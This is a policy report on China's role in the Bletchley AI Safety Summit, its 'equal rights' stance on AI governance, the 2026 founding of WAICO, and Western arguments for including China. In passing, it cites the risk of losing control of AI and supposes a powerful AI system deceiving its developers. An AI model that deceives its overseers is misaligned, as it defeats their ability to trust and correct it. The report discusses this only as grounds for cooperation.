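# China in international AI safety declarations, and the Western debate over including it

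## What China agreed to at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement by governments on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries agreed to it on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day conference that the British government held at Bletchley Park, an estate north of London. Two days earlier the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that does not include China, had agreed a non-binding code of conduct for companies that develop such systems. The summit was the first Western-led effort on the subject to include a Chinese minister. Some Western politicians and analysts had argued before the summit about whether China belongs in such agreements, and the debate has continued since. Much of it rests on what China promised at Bletchley, although China and the other parties to the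 declaration all promised rather little.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. In November 2023, those were GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, and its equivalents. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines the term a little more broadly, to include narrow, specialised systems that could do comparable harm.

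AI safety is work to prevent AI from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or loss of human control. Chinese officials use the phrase more broadly, to include political content and social stability. Two governments can therefore endorse the same sentence about "AI safety" but have different work in mind.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. Britain launched the first one at the summit, and the United States announced its own in the same week. Until then, only the companies that built the models had tested their safety, as Prime Minister Rishi Sunak complained at Bletchley. The British institute's first job was to prepare a process for testing the models due for release in 2024.

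Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad. The relevant ones here are mainly American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the United States introduced in October 2022 and tightened about two weeks before the summit opened. The two largest AI powers therefore met at Bletchley to discuss shared risks while the United States was trying to keep China from buying the hardware that frontier models run on.

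A declaration is a political statement, so a government that ignores it breaks no law and risks, at most, damage to its reputation. A treaty binds a state in international law once the state has consented to it, and its drafters can add inspectors, reporting duties or a court. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. It also records that Britain and others welcomed a treaty on AI and human rights, then under negotiation at the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation.

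### The invitation

Sunak had first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded" countries, but on 19 September 2023 his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. Cleverly argued that nobody could keep the public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. The timing was awkward because news had broken that month that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested under the Official Secrets Act. When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman replied that it was an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). The spokesman left it to Beijing to decide whom to send, and Downing Street would not say whether the invitation had gone to President Xi Jinping. Politico later reported that it had.

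China accepted the invitation, but the British government was still unsure it would attend. On 26 October, six days before the opening, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said that he expected the Chinese but would wait to see who turned up, and Sunak would not say with "100% certainty" that they would come. LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023) reported both remarks and a letter in which Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to withdraw the invitation. On 30 October, *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, still treated China's participation as a matter of controversy and speculation.

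The doubt over China's attendance ended on 31 October. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, and two of China's largest technology companies, Alibaba and Tencent, among the confirmed attendees. On the opening day, the news agency AFP reported that it was still unclear at what level China would take part, in a story The Star published as *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023).

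China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He ranked below the US representatives, who were Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the first day and Vice President Kamala Harris on the second. But few heads of government attended, and AFP named Italy's Giorgia Meloni as one of them.

### Which meetings China joined

China took part fully in the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists an opening plenary with remarks by "nations at the frontier of AI development", then eight roundtables, four on kinds of risk and four on what companies, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Wu said at the plenary that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. The delegation then joined the safety discussions and planned to hold bilateral talks on the sidelines, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation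 at summit* by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

A Chinese scientist, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also chaired the roundtable on unpredictable jumps in capability. The Academy attended as an academic body, not as part of the government. The roundtable's conclusions, published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are blunter than anything in the Declaration: potential benefits do not justify rushing safety testing, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly.

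China's part in the second day is less clear. The schedule had two parallel meetings, one of a "small group" of governments, companies and experts with Sunak, and one of ministers under Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Early reports said China was absent. Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, a Reuters story, described China as "not present on Thursday", and a second Reuters dispatch also said its representatives did not take part in the day's talks.

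A day later, Reuters gave a different account. *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023) reports that, according to the Chinese science ministry, Wu attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday. But Britain had not listed China among the participants, and Wu was not in the handshakes or the group photograph. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. On Wednesday, Dowden had hinted at the reason for this silence when he said that like-minded countries would hold some sessions that it might not be appropriate for China to join.

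China was not completely absent, then, unless the ministry invented Wu's attendance, which Britain did not deny. It is less clear which meeting he attended. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the summit, places him in the closed-door meetings of government leaders, while the ministry mentioned only a ministerial meeting. Dowden, Donelan and Cleverly between them chaired three roundtables that day, on priorities to 2028 and on future collaboration, but the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) do not list who attended. Wu's attendance at one of these would reconcile the ministry's account with Sunak's guest list, but no published record confirms it.

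China did not join the day's main agreement, in which ten countries, the European Union and a group of mostly American AI companies backed government-led testing of new models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. They also planned to share the results where they could do so securely. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) contains the full text, and Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* describes the agreement as legally non-binding. The Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not joined.

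Seventeen other countries that had agreed to the Declaration, among them India, Brazil and Switzerland, were also missing from the testing plan, so China's absence may not mean much on its own. But the plan was about governments and the developers in their own countries, and China, unlike most of the seventeen, had large developers at home. Alibaba and Tencent had come to Bletchley, but neither is on the list of companies.

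China and all the other countries in attendance also supported a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned the report from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries.

### What the text recognises

The Declaration opens with the benefits of AI and its everyday risks, such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. Readers might not expect some of this language from Beijing. The governments welcome efforts "to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms" and put the protection of human rights first in a list of matters that need attention, but they define none of these terms.

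In the declaration's best-known passage, the governments recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They name two ways this could happen. One is misuse, such as using a model to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. The text mentions only the "domains" of cybersecurity and biotechnology; the specific examples come from the roundtables. The other is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the worry that a system will pursue something its makers never meant and that they will be unable to correct it. The governments add that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict.

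The Declaration's wording on control is more cautious than what delegates discussed the same day. At the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, participants judged that current models posed no existential risk but that they could not rule one out for future models. They thought tighter restrictions on some frontier development, perhaps even a pause, might be suitable. Neither "existential" nor "pause" appears in the Declaration. Still, China and the United States endorsed the same statement that frontier AI might do catastrophic damage, including through loss of control.

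Under the Bletchley Declaration, developers of unusually powerful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making those systems safe, including by testing them. The governments encourage these developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but do not require it.

### What the text resolves to do

In the Bletchley Declaration, China and the other signatories resolve to cooperate on frontier AI risks. They agree to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and build a common scientific understanding of them, and to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". They also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to maintain a global dialogue, and they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

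The word "respective" is crucial to the second part of the agenda because it leaves each country to make its own policy. The governments say their approaches may differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that occurs twice in the Declaration. One government may license its most powerful models, another may rely on promises from companies, and a third may mainly police what chatbots say about politics. All three could claim to be building a risk-based policy, and nothing in the Declaration would give the others grounds to object.

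The phrase "as appropriate" has a similar effect. It appears three times, including in the main promise, where the governments will cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act". There it qualifies only "act", the one verb of the three that might burden a government. The text names no committee or chair to decide what is appropriate, so each government decides for itself. The governments merely "note" the relevance of cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct", and they qualify even that with "where appropriate".

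The Declaration's loose wording also suited the United States and the EU, which had very different domestic approaches, so it does not look like a special concession to China. According to the Chair's Summary, many participants agreed in discussion that countries could make their rules compatible without making them uniform. The summary mentions the EU's AI Act, the American mix of voluntary measures and an executive order, and China's own framework together. The loose wording makes the Declaration a poor standard for judging any government's later conduct, because its terms would be hard to breach even for a country that acted against its spirit.

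### Signed, agreed or represented

The official text of the Declaration has no signature block. It ends with a list under the words "The countries represented were", and the UK government web page that introduces it, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), calls it a declaration "agreed by countries attending". AFP nevertheless reported that 28 countries and the EU had signed it, and Reuters reported that Wu had signed it in person on the Wednesday.

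Officials used "signed" as loosely as the reporters did. A week later, the British technology department told Parliament that the Declaration had been "signed by 28 governments" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), and the Australian Government used the same verb. "Represented", taken literally, would be too weak, because it could mean only that a country had sent somebody. The Declaration's list seems to record consent and not just presence, since New Zealand was on the British list of confirmed attendees but not on the Declaration's, and it "joined the commitment" in October 2024. "Agreed to" is the safest description of what China did. The choice of verb makes no legal difference, because even signing a political statement creates no legal duty.

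AFP's misquotation of the Declaration matters more. The agency reported that the countries agreed on an urgent need to "collectively manage" the risks through "a new joint global effort", but those words are not in the text. A reader who knew the Declaration only from such reports would wrongly think that China and the other countries had promised to manage the risks jointly.

### What the text lacks

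The Declaration sets no threshold of capability or computing power at which a developer must stop, and no test that a model must pass before release. Some participants suggested presuming that models are dangerous until someone proves them safe, with "gates" to pass before deployment. The Chair's Summary lists these ideas among the more ambitious policies to discuss at future sessions. Donelan told AFP that the summit was not designed to produce "a blueprint for global legislation".

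The only future date in the declaration is the year of the next meeting. No government has to publish a policy, report an accident or open a laboratory by any deadline. The declaration provides for no inspections, so no government gained a way to check what happens inside another's companies or ministries. It also provides for no penalties, secretariat or budget. It does not mention military AI or chips, the two subjects in this field on which Washington and Beijing distrust each other most.

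The declaration also has no clause on equal rights. In the closest passages, the governments mention "inclusive AI and bridging the digital divide" and welcome policies that could help developing countries strengthen their capacity in AI. China had pressed for a larger voice for those countries at the summit, and it could be content with these lines. But they do not give every state an equal right to build and use AI and to share in making its rules. Wu claimed that right in his speech, and the other governments did not adopt it.

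## China's official position on equal rights in AI

At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui stated China's position that "countries regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use ...", according to an official translation quoted by Reuters. Chinese officials have since based several policy documents on this principle and, in July 2026, an international organisation in Shanghai.

Chinese officials use "equal rights" to cover four claims, and another government could accept any one of them and reject the rest. They want every country to have access to AI, an equal voice in making international rules, and the freedom to regulate AI at home in its own way. They also want the countries that are ahead in AI to help those that are behind.

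### The texts behind the position

Wu's position predated the summit. Two weeks earlier, on 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The delegation promoted the Initiative at Bletchley, according to Xinhua. In May 2025, in remarks that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said China had used the Initiative to call for AI that people can monitor and trace, for laws that keep AI under human control, and for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries in developing and governing AI.

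Wu's remarks on safety were close to what his British hosts wanted to hear. He called for a testing system "based on AI risk levels" and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Reuters material in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He presented equal rights as a companion to safety rules, as Chinese officials generally have since.

In July 2024, the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) repeated the three-part formula. The declaration came out of the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. It uses "we" throughout but ends without a list of governments that agreed to it, so it is better evidence of what China wants than of what anyone else has accepted.

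At a conference in July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose 13 points range from computing infrastructure and technical standards to training for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organization there, as China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The most senior statement so far is Xi's speech opening the 2026 conference on 17 July, which Xinhua published in English as *Full text* (Xi, 2026).

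### Access to the technology

The Shanghai Declaration calls for access to hardware as well as knowledge. It promises to "avoid technical barriers", make technology transfer easier and "promote fair distribution of AI infrastructure". It also calls for every country to enjoy its equal rights "without any form of discrimination". Two years later, Xi asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and not to place one country's security above that of others.

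Neither passage mentions chips or the United States, but both seem aimed at US restrictions on chip exports. Beijing Review's *Pacific Dialogue*, a Chinese state magazine article from November 2023, places Wu's sentence just below a complaint about American bans on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article published in Singapore in October 2026, presents Xi's words as a plain rebuttal of US policy. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, an Italian newspaper article from November 2026, goes further and says Xi openly criticised curbs on semiconductor exports. This overstates the passage, since Xi named no country or product in it.

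How much a right to develop AI would require of the United States depends on what the right means. If it means only that nobody may stop a country from building its own AI, an American refusal to sell chips does not violate it, because refusing to sell does not forbid anyone to build. However, the United States also applies its rules to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, which is harder to describe as merely refusing to sell. If the right means that others must supply what a country needs, the United States would have to drop its chip controls altogether.

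The phrase "without any form of discrimination" suggests that a government could still restrict dangerous technology, but only based on its performance or use, and on the same terms for every buyer. The American chip controls would break this rule because they treat buyers differently depending on their country. The rule would also apply to China when it is the seller.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a very similar right. Its parties have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", but in exchange the parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. The Shanghai Declaration claims the right for AI but offers no such exchange. It calls on countries to build testing and assessment systems "in light of their national conditions" and gives outsiders no role in checking the results.

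Access can also mean access to finished models. At Bletchley, Wu called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public, and Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download and adapt. Speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called this open-source strategy "an enormous global success," according to a United Nations transcript. If American developers released their best models in the same way, a country without its own advanced chips could get much of the benefit by renting hardware.

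Openness carries a safety risk, though, because an open release cannot be reversed, as Yi Zeng's roundtable had warned at Bletchley. The claim to access can therefore conflict with the promise of human control, and the Chinese texts contain no rule for choosing between them.

### A voice in making the rules

Gale and Xing (2023), in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, reported that Wu wanted developing countries, or the "Global South", to have more say in AI governance. The Shanghai Declaration calls for a governance mechanism "of a global scope", with the United Nations as "the main channel" and more "representation and voice" for developing countries.

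The choice of the UN matters because each of the 193 members has one vote in its General Assembly, so the G7 countries have only seven votes between them. China and the developing countries have no vote in the G7's own meetings on AI. The Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, complained in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented.

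If other governments accepted this claim in full, they would have to stop settling AI rules in small groups and bring them, including the G7's code of conduct and the Bletchley testing plan, to a body where every country votes. Western governments can reply that those agreements bind nobody, inside or outside the group. But the claim has some force, whoever makes it, because the leading American developers sell worldwide, and whatever a few governments agree with them about testing or release will shape the products that people in Kenya or Peru can use.

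A more modest version of equal rights would only require small groups to consult outsiders and publish their decisions. The Chinese texts do not specify how much say in decisions is enough. China has also not given up working in small groups itself. In September 2026, it agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States that includes no other country.

### Each state's freedom to regulate

According to the Shanghai Declaration, all countries should write AI laws "based on their own national conditions", and AI suppliers should obey the laws of the country that receives their product and respect its "economic and social systems, religious and cultural traditions and values". In 2026, Xi made culture a separate principle, saying that AI should not undermine the uniqueness of different countries' cultures.

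Accepting this claim would require the least change from other governments, because they conceded most of it in the Bletchley Declaration. Companies would have to do more. An American developer whose chatbot operates in a country that bans insults to its ruler would have to enforce the ban, and a Chinese developer in Europe would have to satisfy European law. Accepting the claim would also stop governments from making cooperation depend on a partner's politics. The founding agreement of China's new organisation likewise stresses open participation "without conditions tied to political systems or values", according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*.

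Letting each state decide is reasonable for political content or privacy, where most of the effects are domestic, but much less so for the catastrophic risks that the Bletchley governments recognised. If a developer in one country releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, people in other countries may die, even if the developer followed its own country's rules. Other governments that want to object need a common standard to appeal to.

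Chinese officials do want common standards of some kind. Xi called for governments to coordinate "governance rules and technical standards" and to form a global framework "at an early date". He and the drafters of the Shanghai Declaration can support both common standards and each country's freedom to regulate only if the shared rules leave domestic law alone, or if each government consents to every rule that binds it. Either way, an equal voice in writing the rules can achieve only so much, because any country may decline to apply them.

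### Help for poorer countries

At Bletchley, the Chinese delegation spoke of an "intelligence gap" and a "governance capacity gap" between rich and poor countries. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai lists the problems that such phrases refer to: too little infrastructure, expensive technology, models that work badly in local languages, and governments with few people who can regulate AI or help write international rules.

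Xi made three specific pledges in July 2026. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. It will set up centres for applying AI with six regional or political groupings, including the African Union, the League of Arab States and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

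These measures are useful but small relative to the gap. The training amounts to 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, some of them in seminars. Xi's list includes no sum of money or computing power, although infrastructure is the first item on Fudan's list. Guterres said at the same conference that developing countries must have affordable computing power.

Western governments could meet this claim without giving China any concessions on chips. They would need to pay for training and computing time and include developing countries in their own programmes. If they think China's offers are meant to buy influence, the obvious response is to make developing countries better offers.

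### What changed between 2023 and 2026

China's principles changed less than its emphasis. In 2026 Xi still called for human control, as Wu had, and still wanted more for developing countries. But he did not repeat the "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" formula in his four main points. Instead he spoke of a "just and equitable" system and warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI", language that former colonies will recognise.

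His objection to the use of national security was more pointed than anything in the reported parts of Wu's speech. The 2024 drafters had come close with "technical barriers" and "discrimination", but those terms could refer to many things. By 2026 the Chinese president was himself asking other countries to oppose the reasoning Washington gives for its chip controls.

China's language on the United Nations also softened. In 2024 the UN was to be "the main channel", but in 2026 Xi asked governments to recognise its "important role". The change may not mean much, since it rests on two words in an official translation and Chinese officials still say they support the UN. But the new wording was consistent with Xi's praise, soon afterwards, for an organisation outside the UN.

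The largest change is that China now does more than ask for equal rights. In 2023 Wu could only state his claim at another government's summit. By 2026 China had its own organisation, with a treaty, a headquarters and members.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was founded a year after Li's proposal. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join before representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended.

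Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It is not a UN agency. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes it as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

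#### Powers and priorities

Nothing in the official accounts suggests that WAICO can give its members orders. Xinhua reported in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with non-members or put unnecessary constraints on its AI development. This amounts to the same claim about freedom to regulate. The agreement has provisions on structure, membership and decision-making, but neither Xinhua nor the ministry explained in these accounts how members will vote, which is a major omission for a body based on equal voice.

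According to Xinhua, WAICO has three priorities. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage open-source development and help members bring AI into their industries. The third is to support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards and ensuring that different countries' systems work together.

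These priorities do not include testing frontier models, though the RCC lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among the objectives. A year earlier, in July 2025, Ma had said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported. The founders have since moved the emphasis from writing rules to spreading the technology. WAICO looks more like a development agency with an interest in standards than a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

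#### Members

By Stan's count, the 29 original signatories were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian ones. They included large developing countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the total was 38.

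The Business Times noted that no G7 or EU country was among WAICO's 29 original members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, France and Germany were therefore absent, as were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most of the other companies whose models had worried the Bletchley governments. WAICO cannot set terms for those companies. It might still influence them indirectly, because if several dozen countries adopt common technical standards, foreign suppliers will have to meet those standards to sell there.

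WAICO's members are formally equal, but China proposed the organisation, hosts it, keeps the treaty documents and is far ahead of most other members in AI. Equal voice would be meaningful if a group of smaller members could defeat a Chinese proposal, but this has not yet been tested.

#### Since July 2026

Since the founding, governments have reported mostly legal steps. In early November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would push to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation for the Global South. His remarks, carried by the business outlet Yicai in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), suggest that the organisation was not yet operating.

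Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, as the Russian news site Vesti reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The date the treaty takes effect is uncertain. The Russian business site Клерк.ру gives 26 November 2026 in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

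### The charge of self-interest

Many Western observers think China uses the language of equality to serve its own interests. On this view, China wants to buy advanced chips and can demand them more persuasively on behalf of all countries than for itself. It also wants UN votes and customers for its technology, both of which developing countries can supply. Outlook Business described the proposed organisation as a move to counter Western dominance, and La Verità wrote in a headline that China wants to dictate the rules.

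The charge is at least half right. Beijing Review moves straight from the chip bans to China's role as a "responsible representative of developing countries", so foreign critics did not invent the connection. WAICO's matching of supply with demand will presumably help Chinese suppliers. China's wording also appears outside its own statements. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reports that the members of this security and economic grouping, which includes China and Russia, promise to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", almost the same words that Xi used in Shanghai.

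But this charge overlooks the other countries' own reasons for supporting China's position. The post-Soviet states in the RCC welcomed WAICO as a step towards rules that serve countries "actively building their own digital capacity" as well as the advanced ones. Kazakhstan sent its minister for artificial intelligence to sign, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Iran's ambassador spoke of "equitable use of and access to AI". At a UN meeting in Geneva earlier that month, Iran's requests had included a regional AI academy and a joint fund for start-ups. Guterres, who does not represent a country, told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

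This evidence has limits. Diplomats at a signing ceremony are likely to praise what they are signing. Iran and Russia are under Western sanctions and share China's motive for disliking export controls. The 38 countries that joined are about a fifth of the UN's membership, so most developing countries have not joined the organisation that China says it created to answer their call. They may agree with China about representation but not want a Chinese institution to provide it. Guterres's speech also included the protection of human rights and common approaches to testing across borders, which Chinese officials stress much less.

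Defenders of the position can also reply that a principle can be sound even if it benefits whoever states it. Small countries favour equal votes in international bodies because equal votes help them, but that doesn't settle whether equal votes are fair. American officials who defend export controls have an interest in the American lead, which does not make their security arguments wrong. China's motives do matter for predicting whether it will keep to the principle when doing so is against its interests. Others could learn something about that by watching whether China accepts the result if it loses a vote in WAICO, or whether it sells advanced technology to a rival on the terms it demands for itself.

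Judged without regard to who proposes them, the four claims vary in strength. The case for help, and for a larger voice for countries that will live with AI developed elsewhere, is strong. The freedom to regulate is reasonable for harms that stay within a country's borders. The claim to access is the hardest to assess, partly because Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security implies that a state may withhold some technology from a rival on those grounds, within limits. China and the United States then disagree about where those limits lie, and neither Xi nor the Shanghai Declaration proposed any.

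## The case for including China

Supporters of inclusion think China should take a full part in multilateral work on AI safety. Those in the West argue from their own countries' interests, and rarely claim, as Chinese officials do, that China has a right to a seat. They say that protection from dangerous AI requires the cooperation of the countries that can build it. British ministers made this case in the autumn of 2023, when they defended China's invitation to the Bletchley summit against critics in their own party. Scientists and policy researchers have since added to it.

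### The British government's defence

The Independent reported that James Cleverly presented the invitation as part of an existing policy on China. The government's policy, set out in a written answer published on 17 October (UK Parliament, 2023), was to protect Britain's institutions and infrastructure, align with partners, and engage with China where that served the national interest. This let ministers accuse China of spying and invite it to a summit in the same month without contradicting themselves.

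Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave a fuller defence at the Royal Society in London, six days before the summit. His government had just published its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. He spoke of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and, in the least likely but most extreme cases, a complete loss of control over AI. He argued that Britain could not deal with these risks alone because "AI does not respect borders", and that a serious strategy had to involve "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

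Sunak said that governments did not yet share an understanding of AI risks and could not hope to work together without one. He therefore wanted a first international statement on what the risks were, and an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.

Other ministers gave different reasons. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the London newspaper City A.M. in an interview, *UK minister*, that having a Chinese method of ensuring safety and a separate one for everybody else "would not be safe." Jeremy Hunt, the finance minister, thought democracies had to include China if they hoped to affect how Xi's government used AI, according to *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China’s invitation to AI summit*, a copy of a Politico report.

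Chatham House added that China was among the most capable AI countries, had already written detailed AI regulations, and had deployed tools that showed some of AI's risks in practice. It also thought that China's presence would help Britain's bid to lead on AI governance, since several G7 leaders were staying away. This last argument gave a British prime minister good reason to want China to attend, but it doesn't address whether China's attendance would make anyone safer.

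### Harm that crosses borders

The argument that AI risks cross borders is simplest for misuse by criminals and terrorists. A government that regulates only its own developers, whether in China or Britain, leaves its public exposed to models built abroad. In arguing for British–Chinese cooperation, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy institute, pointed out that nobody wants a terrorist to be able to develop a biological weapon easily, whichever country the model came from. No government wants a powerful AI system to deceive its developers either, especially if the system is used in that government's armed forces or critical infrastructure. This argument requires only that the Chinese government wants to avoid being attacked or deceived, and does not depend on its goodwill.

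In April 2026, a group of Chinese and Western scientists said they expected that within a year, people with minimal resources would be able to carry out some kinds of cyberattack that had previously required a state. In their statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they said the United States and China had "a particular responsibility for coordination".

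Chinese officials have expressed a similar concern. The chair's statement from the July 2026 conference in Shanghai emphasised cooperation to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminals from abusing AI, according to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) reported that the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, had found that countries as different as the United States, China, India and Brazil were adopting complementary approaches to the most severe risks.

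The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official Chinese statements, from the 2017 national AI plan to Xi's speech in Shanghai. The collection is good evidence that senior Chinese officials discuss AI risk in public. But MIRI chose statements it found encouraging, so they are poor evidence of how much AI risk matters to Beijing compared with growth or military power.

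The common interest also doesn't cover every AI risk. Chatham House noted in its comment on the summit that Britain and its allies had blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for a large cyberattack in 2021 on Microsoft Exchange, an email system. A government can want to keep cyber weapons from criminals while using them itself. Biological terrorism is a better subject for cooperation because an engineered disease could spread back to the country that helped create it.

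Even a fully shared interest shows only that other countries have a stake in what China does. To show that inviting China to a summit will change its behavior, supporters of inclusion rely on separate arguments about rules, AI races, contact and institutions.

### Rules that leave out a leading developer

An agreement on AI safety binds, at most, the countries that join it. If China stays out, its developers can release a model that the members would have delayed, and users in the member countries may be able to download it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Rules without China could therefore still cover most of the hardware, but a country's share of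 the hardware is a poor measure of its share of the danger, because a single openly released model can spread everywhere.

Leaving China out also gives companies an excuse to resist safety tests. An American company can tell its government that Chinese competitors face no such test, and a Chinese company can make the same argument to its government about American competitors. Neither can use this argument if both governments accept the same test and each believes the other is applying it.

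In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Chinese and Western scientists proposed a way to enforce common rules. A country's developers would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its domestic regulations met global standards. The threat of losing that access would be much weaker without China, because excluded developers could still sell to more than a billion people there, and weaker still without the United States.

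### The race as a two-player game

A game with made-up payoffs can show how the excuse to race works. Suppose two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the country making the choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Fast** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both countries do better if both are careful (a payoff of 4 each) than if both are fast (2 each). A country that is careful while its rival is fast gets nothing. What a declaration can achieve depends on the payoff for being fast while the rival is careful.

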